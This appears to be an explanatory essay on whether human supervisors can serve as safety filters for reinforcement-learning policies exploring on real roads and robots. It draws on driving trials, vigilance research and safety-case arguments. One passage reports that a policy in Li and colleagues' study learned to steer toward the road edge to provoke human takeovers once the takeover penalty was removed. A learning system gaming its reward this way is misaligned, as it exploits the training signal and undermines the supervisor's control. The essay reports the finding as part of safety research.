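# Human supervisors as the safety filter for exploring learned policies

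## Exploring policies, safety filters and the three tasks of a backstop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, robots that walk or grasp, and cars that steer themselves. A bad trial does almost no harm in a game or simulator, but a real machine can hit someone, so a person often watches it during training and stands ready to take over. In a car, this supervisor is called the safety driver. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether a person can do the job reliably, and much of the disagreement depends on what the job consists of.

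### How a policy learns

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car, a Renault Twizy, to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the information the system acts on at a given moment, which for the Twizy was one camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle. The *action* is what the system does next, which for the Twizy was to set a steering angle and a target speed. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. The engineers rewarded forward speed and ended each run when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance the car covered without help. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, here a neural network that started with random settings. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over a whole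 run, so an action with no immediate benefit can still rate highly if it leads to good states later.

To discover better actions, a policy has to try some other than those it currently rates highest. This is called exploration. On the Twizy, it meant adding random noise to the policy's commands. Kendall and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between the usefulness of the noise and the driver's comfort. Widely varying noise covered more situations, but gentler noise that kept drifting back towards zero was easier for the driver to anticipate. When random commands alone steered the car, the driver had to take over about every seven metres.

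Some of the untried actions will be dangerous, and the learner has no way to know which. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that a learner with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a choice between two untried actions, which it calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the learner has observed distinguishes them. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the system after each run. That assumption fails on a road, where good driving after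 a crash cannot make up for the crash.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about agents that are certain to eventually become optimal in any environment a computer could in principle simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless some course of action in its environment gives near-perfect reward forever, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to cause its own destruction, which the paper counts as incapacitated. A lane-following car doesn't need such a broad guarantee, and the theorem does not predict that every learner will crash. But for agents that do have the guarantee, a better exploration schedule alone cannot remove the danger.

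The solution is for the policy to learn about danger from something other than its own mistakes. Engineers can train it in a simulator first, start it off by imitating human demonstrations, or give it a model that predicts harm before it happens, much as chemists avoid substances to which no human has ever been exposed. Saunders and colleagues consider all three promising but find problems with the first two: for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and a policy that began as a safe imitation can learn dangerous behaviour through further trial and error. Something therefore still has to catch the remaining bad actions as they occur.

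### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Control engineers call such a device a safety filter. *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), defines it as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. According to the review, every filter has a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback. The monitor checks whether the policy's proposed action is safe. If it is not, the intervention scheme determines whether the filter switches to another controller or looks for a safe action close to the proposed one. The fallback is a behaviour, such as braking to a stop, that can keep the system safe from then on. It matters even if it never runs, because the monitor allows an action only when the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

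Recent work keeps this scheme. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) adopts the same definition and observes that most existing filters either pass an action or reject it. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) passes a robot's proposed action unchanged if it satisfies a learned safety constraint. Otherwise the filter searches for the nearest action that does, and if the search fails, it hands over to a learned fallback. The filter runs during and after training, so the policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. Formal filters such as shields and control barrier functions calculate these decisions from a mathematical model of the machine.

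A person is not strictly a safety filter, because the definition requires the filter to be automatic, but the safety driver in the Twizy performed all three of the tasks it describes. The driver monitored the car by watching its path. To intervene, the driver took control from the computer by touching the brake, throttle or steering wheel, switching off the automation or pressing the emergency stop. The fallback was to steer the car back to the centre of the lane. The driver also shaped what the policy learned, because the reward stopped at each takeover. A nervous driver who took the wheel too early would have taught the policy that a harmless position was bad.

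An automatic filter checks a command before it reaches the motors, but a human driver sees an action only once the car has begun to carry it out. In their video-game experiments, Saunders and colleagues avoided this delay in a way that isn't possible in traffic. They slowed the game down and let the supervisor block any proposed action before it took effect and substitute a safe one.

### The failure set and the safe set

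Any monitor, human or computed, has to intervene while the system can still avoid the failure set, meaning the states it must never enter, such as those in which a drone is touching a wall. Intervening at the edge of that set is too late. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The collision is already certain, although an onlooker still sees an undamaged drone in free air.

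The line has to go around the safe set instead, which is the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure for all future time. Checking this requires looking only one step ahead. A set of states is safe if none of them is a failure and if, from every state in the set, some available action leads to a state in the set. Choosing such an action at every step keeps the system in the set indefinitely.

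The two lines can be many metres apart. A drone flying at speed *v* that can brake with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 10 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. If the drone is 8 metres from the wall, it has already left the safe set, although even under full braking it won't hit the wall for about another second. If the fallback is a person who takes one second to start braking, the drone travels another 10 metres before it begins to slow, so the last safe point to intervene is 20 metres from the wall.

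*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that whether a safe set exists, and its size and shape, depend on the controller as well as the machine. Its example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken a rule against hitting walls but is about 14 milliseconds from doing so. A slow supervisor has a smaller safe set than a quick one, and has to step in while the scene still looks harmless.

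Hsu and colleagues prove that, given the largest possible safe set, a filter can pass every action that stays inside it and override only those that would immediately leave it. A learner could explore freely behind such a filter without damaging anything, as long as the real machine stays within the uncertainty the model allows for. But nobody can compute the largest safe set for most robots of practical interest, so working filters use a smaller one and block some harmless actions. The most cautious filter would never let the robot move, which would make it safe but useless. Human supervisors face the same trade-off. If they take over at every wobble, the policy can't learn what happens after one, but if they hold back, they risk a miss, a dangerous action that gets through.

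The gap between losing control and seeing the harm can be much longer than a second. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies this idea to the treatment of patients. After a patient enters a dead-end state, the bad outcome may still be a random number of steps away, and the learner would notice it only when it happens. An alarm is most valuable in the states next to the dead-ends, since they may offer the last chance to act.

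### Foreseeing, recognising and intervening

A supervisor therefore must do three things to keep a machine inside its safe set. The first is to foresee the unsafe action, which takes some idea of what the policy may do next and where that would lead. The second is to recognise that the policy is taking that action while there is still time to intervene safely. The third is to intervene in a way that keeps the system in the safe set. A driver who swerves away from a parked car into oncoming traffic fails at the third task.

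Each task depends on the one before it, so a backstop fails if any one of them fails. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in which the last task failed, though with a human pilot in place of a learned policy. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognized the danger at once, while there was still room to pull up. He ordered the student three times to recover, but he could intervene only by radio, and the student was unconscious. An automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

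For a single dangerous action, the chance that the supervisor averts the harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(averted) = P(foresees) × P(recognises in time | foresees) × P(intervenes correctly | foresees and recognises in time)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is conditional on success at the earlier tasks, so the formula does not assume that the tasks are independent. Independence would be unrealistic, because a tired supervisor is worse at all of them. If each factor is 99 per cent, the product is about 97 per cent, or about three misses in every hundred dangerous actions.

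The same rule applies over a training run. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances at each step, given no earlier catastrophe. If the 97 per cent holds for each of 100 dangerous actions, the chance of catching them all is only about 5 per cent. The overall chance therefore depends as much on the number of dangerous actions as on the supervisor's skill. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) accordingly want the safety case for a road test to cover both the failures that testers expect and how effective their supervisors are in practice against such failures.

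How hard the chain is to complete depends heavily on the type of danger. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction just before it happens can still avert it. In the video game Pong, for example, they declared a strip at the bottom of the screen off limits. Entering it is locally avoidable because the paddle can always move up just before it would enter. But losing a point often can't be averted at the last moment, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier.

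A locally avoidable catastrophe is one where the edge of the safe set lies right beside the failure set, so the danger becomes visible at nearly the last safe moment. The supervisor needs almost no foresight and no skill at the game itself, only the ability to notice that the paddle is near the strip, or that a car at walking pace is drifting towards the verge. When the error comes long before the harm, the supervisor must understand the task well enough to see what a harmless-looking move will lead to. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so success there is weak evidence about the other kind. They note that driving has both kinds, and they expect their type of human intervention to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

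### Four positions

Those who accept reliance on the human acknowledge that it carries risk. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on testing prototypes on public roads, admits that the practice endangers the public and compares it with letting teenage novices drive beside a supervising adult. Opponents answer that people cannot stay constantly vigilant. Even Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, grant that human takeovers make training safe but object that fatigue, delay and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train this way. Advocates of formal filters, including Hobbs and colleagues, would put a verified mechanism between the policy and the machine. Its guarantee would hold whatever the policy proposes, as long as the model of the machine is accurate. A fourth group would divide the work. Plaut and colleagues, for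 example, let the learner act alone in familiar situations and have it ask a human mentor, such as a backup driver, for help in unfamiliar ones.

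## The case for relying on a human supervisor

Engineers have to write down what counts as failure and model how the machine moves before they can use a formal filter. A person can start supervising without either. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, an experienced driver slows down because a child may follow, even if nobody wrote a rule about balls. Supporters of human supervision consider this its main advantage, because an exploring policy gets into situations its designers did not think of.

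People can judge many driving behaviours that they cannot easily specify. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, consider it intractable to design by hand a reward that would produce overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other vehicles. A passenger can still tell when a car does one of these badly. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, add that a supervisor can judge situations as the learner reaches them, without having to list the dangerous actions before training starts. This helps when the supervisor has only partial knowledge of the surroundings.

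The same person can also supervise any learning algorithm. In Abel and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor treats the learner as a black box and looks only at the situation and the action. Researchers working on a hard problem tend to try many algorithms with different internal structures, and a human supervisor saves them from redesigning the safeguard for each one.

Who decides when to step in also matters. In some training schemes, people only rate the learner's behaviour afterwards, or demonstrate the right action when the learner prompts them. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, object that such schemes leave the risk unbounded in tasks like driving, because the people in the car do not fully control it. They want a supervisor who can take over at any moment on their own judgement. Training then no longer depends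 on the learner to detect when it needs help, but the supervisor alone must notice when to intervene.

### The comparison with learner drivers

Supervised learning on public roads also has a precedent in driving lessons. Brad Templeton, in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, likens the safety driver to a driving instructor, who often has a second brake pedal. He remembers his own instructor using it when he swerved as a car passed close by. Society lets reckless teenagers onto the road purely so that they can become better drivers. Each lesson improves only one teenager, while what a test car learns goes into every car in the fleet.

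Templeton judges the danger a test car poses to the public by the accident rate of the car and its supervisor together. If that rate is as low as an ordinary driver's, he argues, the test car is no more dangerous than a pizza delivery, a risk the public already accepts for convenience.

The comparison shows how reliable the supervisor must be. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every *M* miles and the supervisor misses a fraction *p* of them, a mistake gets through every *M*/*p* miles. Templeton puts ordinary driving at about one injury accident in two million miles. He also cites reports that test cars needed real help every 13 miles at Uber and every 80,000 miles at Google's project, later Waymo. On the pessimistic assumption that every missed mistake injures someone, a supervisor matching an ordinary driver's record could miss only one mistake in about 154,000 in the Uber car, but one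 in 25 in the Google car.

So the comparison favours cars that already drive fairly well, and a policy that explores from scratch, like the one on Kendall and colleagues' Twizy, is at the other extreme. Templeton himself thinks no system is too poor to test with a safety driver, because frequent interventions keep people alert, as they do with cruise control. He worries more about a "valley of danger", where a car still needs a supervisor but drives well enough to make that person complacent. His remedies include measuring how often supervisors miss things, monitoring their gaze and putting a second person in the car.

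Evidence from learner drivers gives the analogy some support. *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, a release from the US child-health institute NICHD, describes a study that installed cameras and software in the cars of 90 teenagers and 131 parents in Virginia. While the teenagers drove on learner's permits, they crashed or nearly crashed about as often as adults. In their first three months with a licence, they were eight times as likely to do so as in the three months before. Their skills can hardly have worsened that suddenly, so the likely explanation is that the adult was no longer in the car. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, told the reporter Rapaport that the parents' presence "makes all the difference", and that teenagers with licences also drive more safely when a parent rides along.

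But little of this protection comes from grabbing the wheel. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) attributes the low crash rate in supervised practice to "co-driving", in which the adult points out hazards, tells the learner to slow down before a turn and bans phone use. The adult also controls the conditions in which the learner drives. A neural network can't act on a spoken warning during an exploratory run, so the safety driver can only choose the conditions and take over at the last second. Teenagers also start with far better perception and judgement than a random policy. The analogy therefore supports starting in easy conditions under supervision, but it is much weaker evidence that a person can rescue a car from a sudden bad command.

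### The Twizy trial

Kendall and colleagues' 2018 trial showed that a person can guard a policy starting with its first random action. They describe it as the first use of deep reinforcement learning (which trains a neural network) to drive a real car. The car, a Twizy, weighed 500 kilograms and could reach 80 km/h, but the trial took place on a 250-metre private road, and any run ended automatically if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

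Each run continued until the car left its lane and the policy could not recover. The safety driver then took over and steered back to the centre of the road in about 10 seconds, while the on-board computer took about 25 seconds to update the network.

Kendall and colleagues compared two versions of the learner, one that worked directly from the camera's pixels and one that first used a second network to compress each image into a short numerical summary. As baselines, they also tested random commands and a policy that drove straight ahead at constant speed. The table gives the best result for each.

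| Policy | Training runs | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | no takeover needed | 0 |

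The straight-ahead baseline shows that the road required steering. The better learner mastered it after 195.5 metres of training, less than one full length of the road. That is impressive learning, but it left the supervisor very little driving to supervise. A car travelling at 10 km/h covers that distance in about 70 seconds. Even at half that speed, the exploration would have lasted under two and a half minutes, and the rest of the quarter of an hour would have been spent on computing and repositioning.

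### Which conditions carried the safety

Four conditions helped the driver: the low speed, the nearly empty road, the short task and a way of disengaging the automation that did not depend on the policy. Nobody varied them one at a time, but a rough calculation suggests that speed mattered most. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 3.5 metres to stop from 10 km/h and about 33 metres from 50 km/h. Random commands forced a takeover roughly every seven metres. The car covers that distance in 2.6 seconds at 10 km/h but in half a second at 50 km/h, which is less than the driver's reaction time.

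The speed limit was also a simple automatic rule, and it kept the policy at speeds where human reactions were good enough. The human was therefore not the car's only safeguard, even in the trial that supporters of human supervision can most easily cite.

The next most important condition was the empty road. Leaving the lane counted as a failure for the learner, but there was nothing to hit, so a slightly late takeover did little harm. Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the road, and the engineers had built an "undo" function for such cases. The safety driver could abandon the run, and the system would restore the network to its state before the run began. The driver could therefore handle a situation that the reward did not cover. But because those runs were undone, the policy never learned to deal with traffic, and the trial did not test whether a human could keep it safe in traffic.

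The driver did not tire because the task was short, but that made no single takeover easier. The driver could not have intervened without the disengagement path, but a car at motorway speed can have the same pedals and emergency stop. Kendall and colleagues had also tuned the learning settings in a simulator, which reduced the exploration they needed on the road. In the simulator, they found that ending runs conservatively produced a better policy. If that carries over to real cars, a supervisor can take over early without necessarily harming the learning.

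### Blocking an action before it happens

Abel and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement than the safety driver's, called action pruning, in which the supervisor removes dangerous actions from the learner's choices. They illustrate it with a grid of squares, some of which contain lava. The learner gains 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 200 for falling into lava, and scores nothing on any other square. The supervisor checks each move before it happens. If the move leads to lava, the supervisor blocks it, leaves the learner where it was and sends it a penalty of at least 200 points. The learner receives no sign that a person stepped in, and it becomes less likely to try that move again even though it never fell in.

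If the supervisor recognises every dangerous action, the learner never takes one, whatever algorithm it uses. Abel and colleagues also prove a result for supervisors with imperfect knowledge. An action's value is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then does as well as possible. The result applies when the supervisor's estimates of these values are never wrong by more than β and the supervisor blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest.

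This rule always keeps the best action. Each estimate is off by at most β, so the best action's estimate is at most 2β below the highest one. The rule can also keep worse actions, but none more than 4β worse than the best, because a kept action's estimate is at most 2β below the highest and estimation errors can add at most another 2β to the true difference.

In the lava example, a supervisor whose estimates were wrong by as much as 49 points would still block every step into the lava and would never block the best move. Even a rough judge can identify a catastrophe when it is far worse than anything else that can happen. But an action's value includes everything that follows from it. A supervisor who doesn't see that a harmless-looking move leads to a crash ten seconds later may overrate the move by almost the full penalty for the crash, and then the guarantee is worth little.

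Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, where they defined moving the paddle above a certain speed as catastrophic. Over 400,000 actions, an unguarded learner's total score was around five times worse than a guarded one's. They used a short program to block actions instead of a person, because supervising by hand takes a huge amount of work and can slow training unacceptably. The experiment shows that a learner can still learn when some of its actions are blocked, but not how well people do the blocking. Saunders and colleagues studied that question later in 2017, using a human supervisor and Atari games.

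### A human copilot in simulated traffic

Li and colleagues had people supervise a policy in much harder conditions than an empty lane. Their method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), ran in the driving simulator MetaDrive, on roads with other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. The supervisor kept both hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle beside it to take control when danger approached. The policy received no reward for progress and no penalty for collisions, so everything it learned about danger came through the human.

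Training lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for 8,316 of those steps, more than a quarter. The car collided about 30 times during training, compared with about 2,767 times for the closest competitor, a standard reinforcement learner whose reward was reduced for collisions. After training, both policies completed a little over 80 per cent of new test routes.

The ratio of about 90 to 1 reflects both faster learning and fewer collisions per step under human guard. The unguarded learner trained for a million steps, 33 times as many as the guarded one, and had 2.8 collisions per thousand steps against 1.0. Most of the difference therefore came from faster learning. The per-step comparison somewhat understates the human's contribution, because the unguarded learner's average includes a long later period in which it had presumably learned to drive better. Both effects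 matter in practice, since a policy that needs less exploration gives its supervisor fewer dangerous actions to catch.

Thirty collisions in 50 minutes is still one every 100 seconds, even with an attentive person at the wheel who knew the task. That is a good result in a simulator, but on a real road it would end the project on the first day. The trial was also small, with three runs of the main experiment and one participant in each. Participants rested for at least three hours after a session of about an hour.

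Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the danger during training. It rests on two error rates. One, ε, is the chance at each step that the human, when driving, does something unsafe. The other, κ, is a measure of how often the human fails to step in when the policy does. The expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less, is at most

(ε + κ) / (1 − γ)

plus a further term that grows with ε and with the amount of freedom the human allows. The discount factor γ sets how quickly later failures lose weight. In the experiments it was 0.99, which multiplies the human's errors by 100. If ε and κ are each one in a thousand, the first part of the bound is 0.2. The mathematics shows that a reliable guard makes for safe training, but Li and colleagues assume the two error rates are small and do not measure them.

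Li and colleagues found a lag between a faulty action and the human supervisor's response, by which time the policy might already be correcting itself. When they penalised every takeover equally, the policy learned not to move at all. When they removed the penalty, it learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, since that made the human take over and demonstrate. They solved both problems by scaling the penalty to how far the policy's action differed from the human's. But people usually rescued the car by slowing it down, so the trained policy still drove slowly and yielded too often at junctions.

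### What followed, and what supporters can defend

A drone trial shows how much preparation can go into making a human supervisor a sufficient safeguard. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a real 1.6-kilogram drone to fly between obstacles while an operator watched and overrode it by remote control. The obstacles were foam, and the policy could tilt the drone by only about six degrees. The policy had trained in simulation and on 100,000 frames of expert flying before these supervised flights. The operator had to intervene less and less as training went on, but Wang and colleagues still judged it too dangerous to test the real drone without an operator.

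In their simulations, Wang and colleagues replaced the operator with a program that decided when to intervene by imitating recorded human interventions. It prevented about 95 per cent of collisions. They discarded the other 5 per cent of runs so that the learner never saw a crash, but nobody can discard the runs in which a supervisor fails to stop a real drone from crashing.

Later researchers have kept the human supervisor and applied the approach to more tasks. Peng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with HACO's, extended it to other simulators and to the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), an initially untrained policy on a real vehicle needed frequent takeovers at first but eventually finished its route without any. *ParkingWorld* (2026) reviews this line of work and singles out HIL-SERL, which combined recorded demonstrations with live human corrections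 and reached near-perfect performance on a range of real robot-manipulation tasks. Human supervision suits a robot arm at a workbench well because the arm can usually stop and stay put, which a car in traffic or a drone in the air cannot do safely.

Some newer methods also treat the human as a source of error. *ParkingWorld* describes one, SafeHIL-RL, that shares control between person and machine to reduce the risk from unreliable guidance. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that many such systems still handle learning, safety and oversight separately and have few ways to act consistently under uncertainty. Developers who rely on human supervision are thus increasingly adding automatic safeguards.

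Abel and colleagues pointed out that braking at the last second can save a very slow car but comes too late for a fast one. Supporters can therefore defend the claim that a person can guard an exploring policy when trouble develops slowly, the supervisor can see it coming, and the catastrophe is locally avoidable.

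## The case against relying on a human supervisor

Critics of human supervision doubt that drivers stay attentive and skilled once the car needs less help, though they can accept that an attentive driver guarded a slow car on an empty road for a quarter of an hour. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the classic version of this argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about chemical plants and aircraft autopilots, whose operators, much like safety drivers, had to watch the machine and take over if something went wrong.

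### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including handling abnormal situations. Automation also removes the everyday work that kept the operator in practice.

Bainbridge describes how manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may take over like a novice. The takeover also comes when something has already gone wrong, which probably calls for unusual actions.

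Operators lose their sense of the current situation too. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that feel for the process.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concludes that automatic alarms must do this monitoring, then asks who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they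 should not build the plant.

Bainbridge's argument only partly applies to a safety driver. Early in training the driver takes over constantly, which is good practice, and someone who drives an ordinary car won't forget how to steer. But ordinary driving doesn't teach anyone to recover from a policy's sudden bad command, and the driver gets less practice at that as the policy improves. Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For instance, a policy that kept steering against the pull of a soft tyre might look normal until it could no longer correct enough.

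### What a road test has to prove

Koopman and Osyk turn these worries into three requirements for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, the response must handle the failure adequately, and the car's failures must be of a kind and frequency that people can supervise.

A car can violate the last requirement by failing too rarely to keep the supervisor's attention. As with the Uber and Google cars, the rate of uncaught failures is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. If that share stayed constant, every improvement in the car would make testing safer, but Koopman and Osyk argue that it rises as failures become rarer, and they distinguish five regions.

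| How often the car fails | Effect on the supervisor | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerously, every few seconds | Constant emergency | The team should stop the test and go back to development |
| Fairly often, but mostly harmlessly | Expects trouble soon, so tends to stay attentive | Wrong responses and eventual fatigue |
| Infrequently | Loses focus and track of the situation | Late or wrong responses to failures that are still too common |
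| Very rarely, and the car detects most of its own failures | Fairly disengaged | Whether the warning comes early enough |
| Practically never | Has almost nothing to do | The belief that the car never fails may be wrong |

Koopman and Osyk consider the middle region the most dangerous and call it the "valley of degraded supervision". It closely resembles Templeton's "valley of danger", but unlike Templeton, they assume that nobody would take a car from the top row onto a public road. The Twizy started in the top row, on a private road.

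Some invented numbers show how the valley arises. Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors an hour and its supervisor misses 0.1 per cent of them. Then one error gets through every 100 hours. After more training the car makes one error an hour, but the supervisor has relaxed and misses 3 per cent. Now one gets through about every 33 hours, so the test is three times more dangerous even though the car makes a tenth as many errors. Once the car makes one error every 100 hours, even a supervisor who misses 20 per cent lets through only one every 500 hours.

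The danger grows whenever the share of errors the supervisor misses rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. Between the first two stages of the example, errors fall tenfold and the missed share rises thirtyfold. Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical. In them, a test car with a weaker supervisor is for a time more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver.

Koopman and Osyk want supervisors to have more training and stricter checks on their vigilance as a car moves into the middle region. They call the natural response, relaxing supervision as the car gets better, dangerously incorrect. In slides from the year an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Koopman (2018) also told developers not to blame the driver for such failures, because a lone driver's attention can be expected to lapse.

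### A policy that keeps changing

A policy that is still learning passes through several regions, whereas a car with finished software stays in roughly one on a given road. If the policy starts from random commands and ends as a competent driver, it has to cross the middle region unless it improves too fast for the supervisor to relax. The Twizy may have improved that fast, since it learned its short stretch of road in minutes. A policy learning to handle city traffic would probably take much longer.

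The policy can also get worse, because an update that improves one behaviour can damage another. In the invented example, suppose the car has reached 0.01 errors an hour, its supervisor misses 20 per cent of them, and an overnight update returns it to one error an hour. Until the supervisor, who is used to the old policy, notices the change and becomes more careful, 0.2 errors get through every hour. That is 100 times the rate before the update and almost seven times the rate in the valley.

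Koopman and Osyk ask test teams to revisit the safety argument periodically as the failure rate falls. A team training a policy on the road would need to revisit it after any update that might change how often the policy fails. For the Twizy, that could have meant after every run.

### Do early failures keep the supervisor alert?

Templeton argues that frequent interventions keep people alert, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. The operators Bainbridge described watched machines that almost always worked, but an exploring policy fails often, especially at first. Koopman and Osyk partly agree with Templeton, since they expect supervisors to be more attentive when failures are fairly frequent.

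Experiments on road hazards support the reply for the early phase. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each driver did one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another, on a different day, in which 4 per cent did. They missed hazards more than twice as often when hazards were rare. They seem to have become less willing to report a hazard rather than worse at seeing one.

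But the experiments also suggest that the alertness doesn't last. Each session began with 40 practice clips, half of them with hazards, so participants had just seen frequent hazards before the rare-hazard clips began. Kosovicheva and colleagues even told them that hazards would now be rare. In a later experiment, they explained the effect to some participants in advance, and this didn't help either. A supervisor who is alert in the first week of training may therefore be less so by the fifth.

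People can miss rare hazards more often even when those hazards are very dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. When participants learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4 per cent of clips as when they appeared in 50 per cent. An experiment comparing 10 per cent with 1 per cent gave weaker evidence. Participants missed a larger share of hazards at 1 per cent in all four danger groups, but the difference was statistically clear in only one. A session at 1 per cent contained only five or six hazards, which makes any difference hard to detect.

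These results support the claim that rarity causes misses, but they don't produce a valley. Hazards became 12.5 times rarer while the missed share a little more than doubled, so participants missed far fewer hazards in total. The effect was also much smaller when participants got no feedback on their answers, and safety drivers rarely get feedback on mistakes that cause no harm. But participants had to answer after every clip and could take a break every 60 clips. A safety driver doesn't have to give regular answers and can look away for a minute, so the missed share could rise much faster in a real car, and a valley is still plausible, though we don't know how deep it would be.

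Frequent failures also cause problems. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists sustained high workload, as well as rare critical events, among the conditions that reduce vigilance. Even an alert person can respond too late or wrongly. Li and colleagues' simulated car had collisions even though its supervisors took over often. The reply works best for a short, slow trial in which the policy learns quickly, and it hardly applies to the long middle period.

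### Shifts, crews and cameras

Test teams can try to keep the missed share low by shortening shifts, but attention fades faster than tiredness sets in. According to *Underload on the Road*, performance on watching tasks falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off for the next 30 to 90. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Automated driving seems to bring on fatigue about as quickly. In *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), a simulator study at Ford, researchers expected the first signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes without another task, based on earlier studies.

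Cutting a shift from four hours to two should therefore reduce exhaustion but not prevent most of the early decline. To avoid that decline, a team would have to change drivers about every 15 minutes, which is feasible for a small trial but awkward for a fleet.

In theory, a second person in the car should help more. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if one inspector finds 70 per cent of faults, two who work completely independently should find 91 per cent between them. But people who know that someone else is checking often try less hard. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system, and expected only the team's result to count, each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person.

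A drop of that size can cancel the whole benefit of adding a second person. Someone who would find 90 per cent of failures alone would find 67.5 per cent when paired, and two such people would together find about 89 per cent if their misses were independent. Pairs regained their advantage when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. A test team with two people in the car should therefore record what each of them catches, or give them different things to watch, so that neither can leave the job to the other.

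Cymek found more consistent gains when two people inspected the same images one after the other. This would suit a team reviewing recordings after a drive and might reveal errors the safety driver missed, but the second check would come too late to stop the car from hitting someone.

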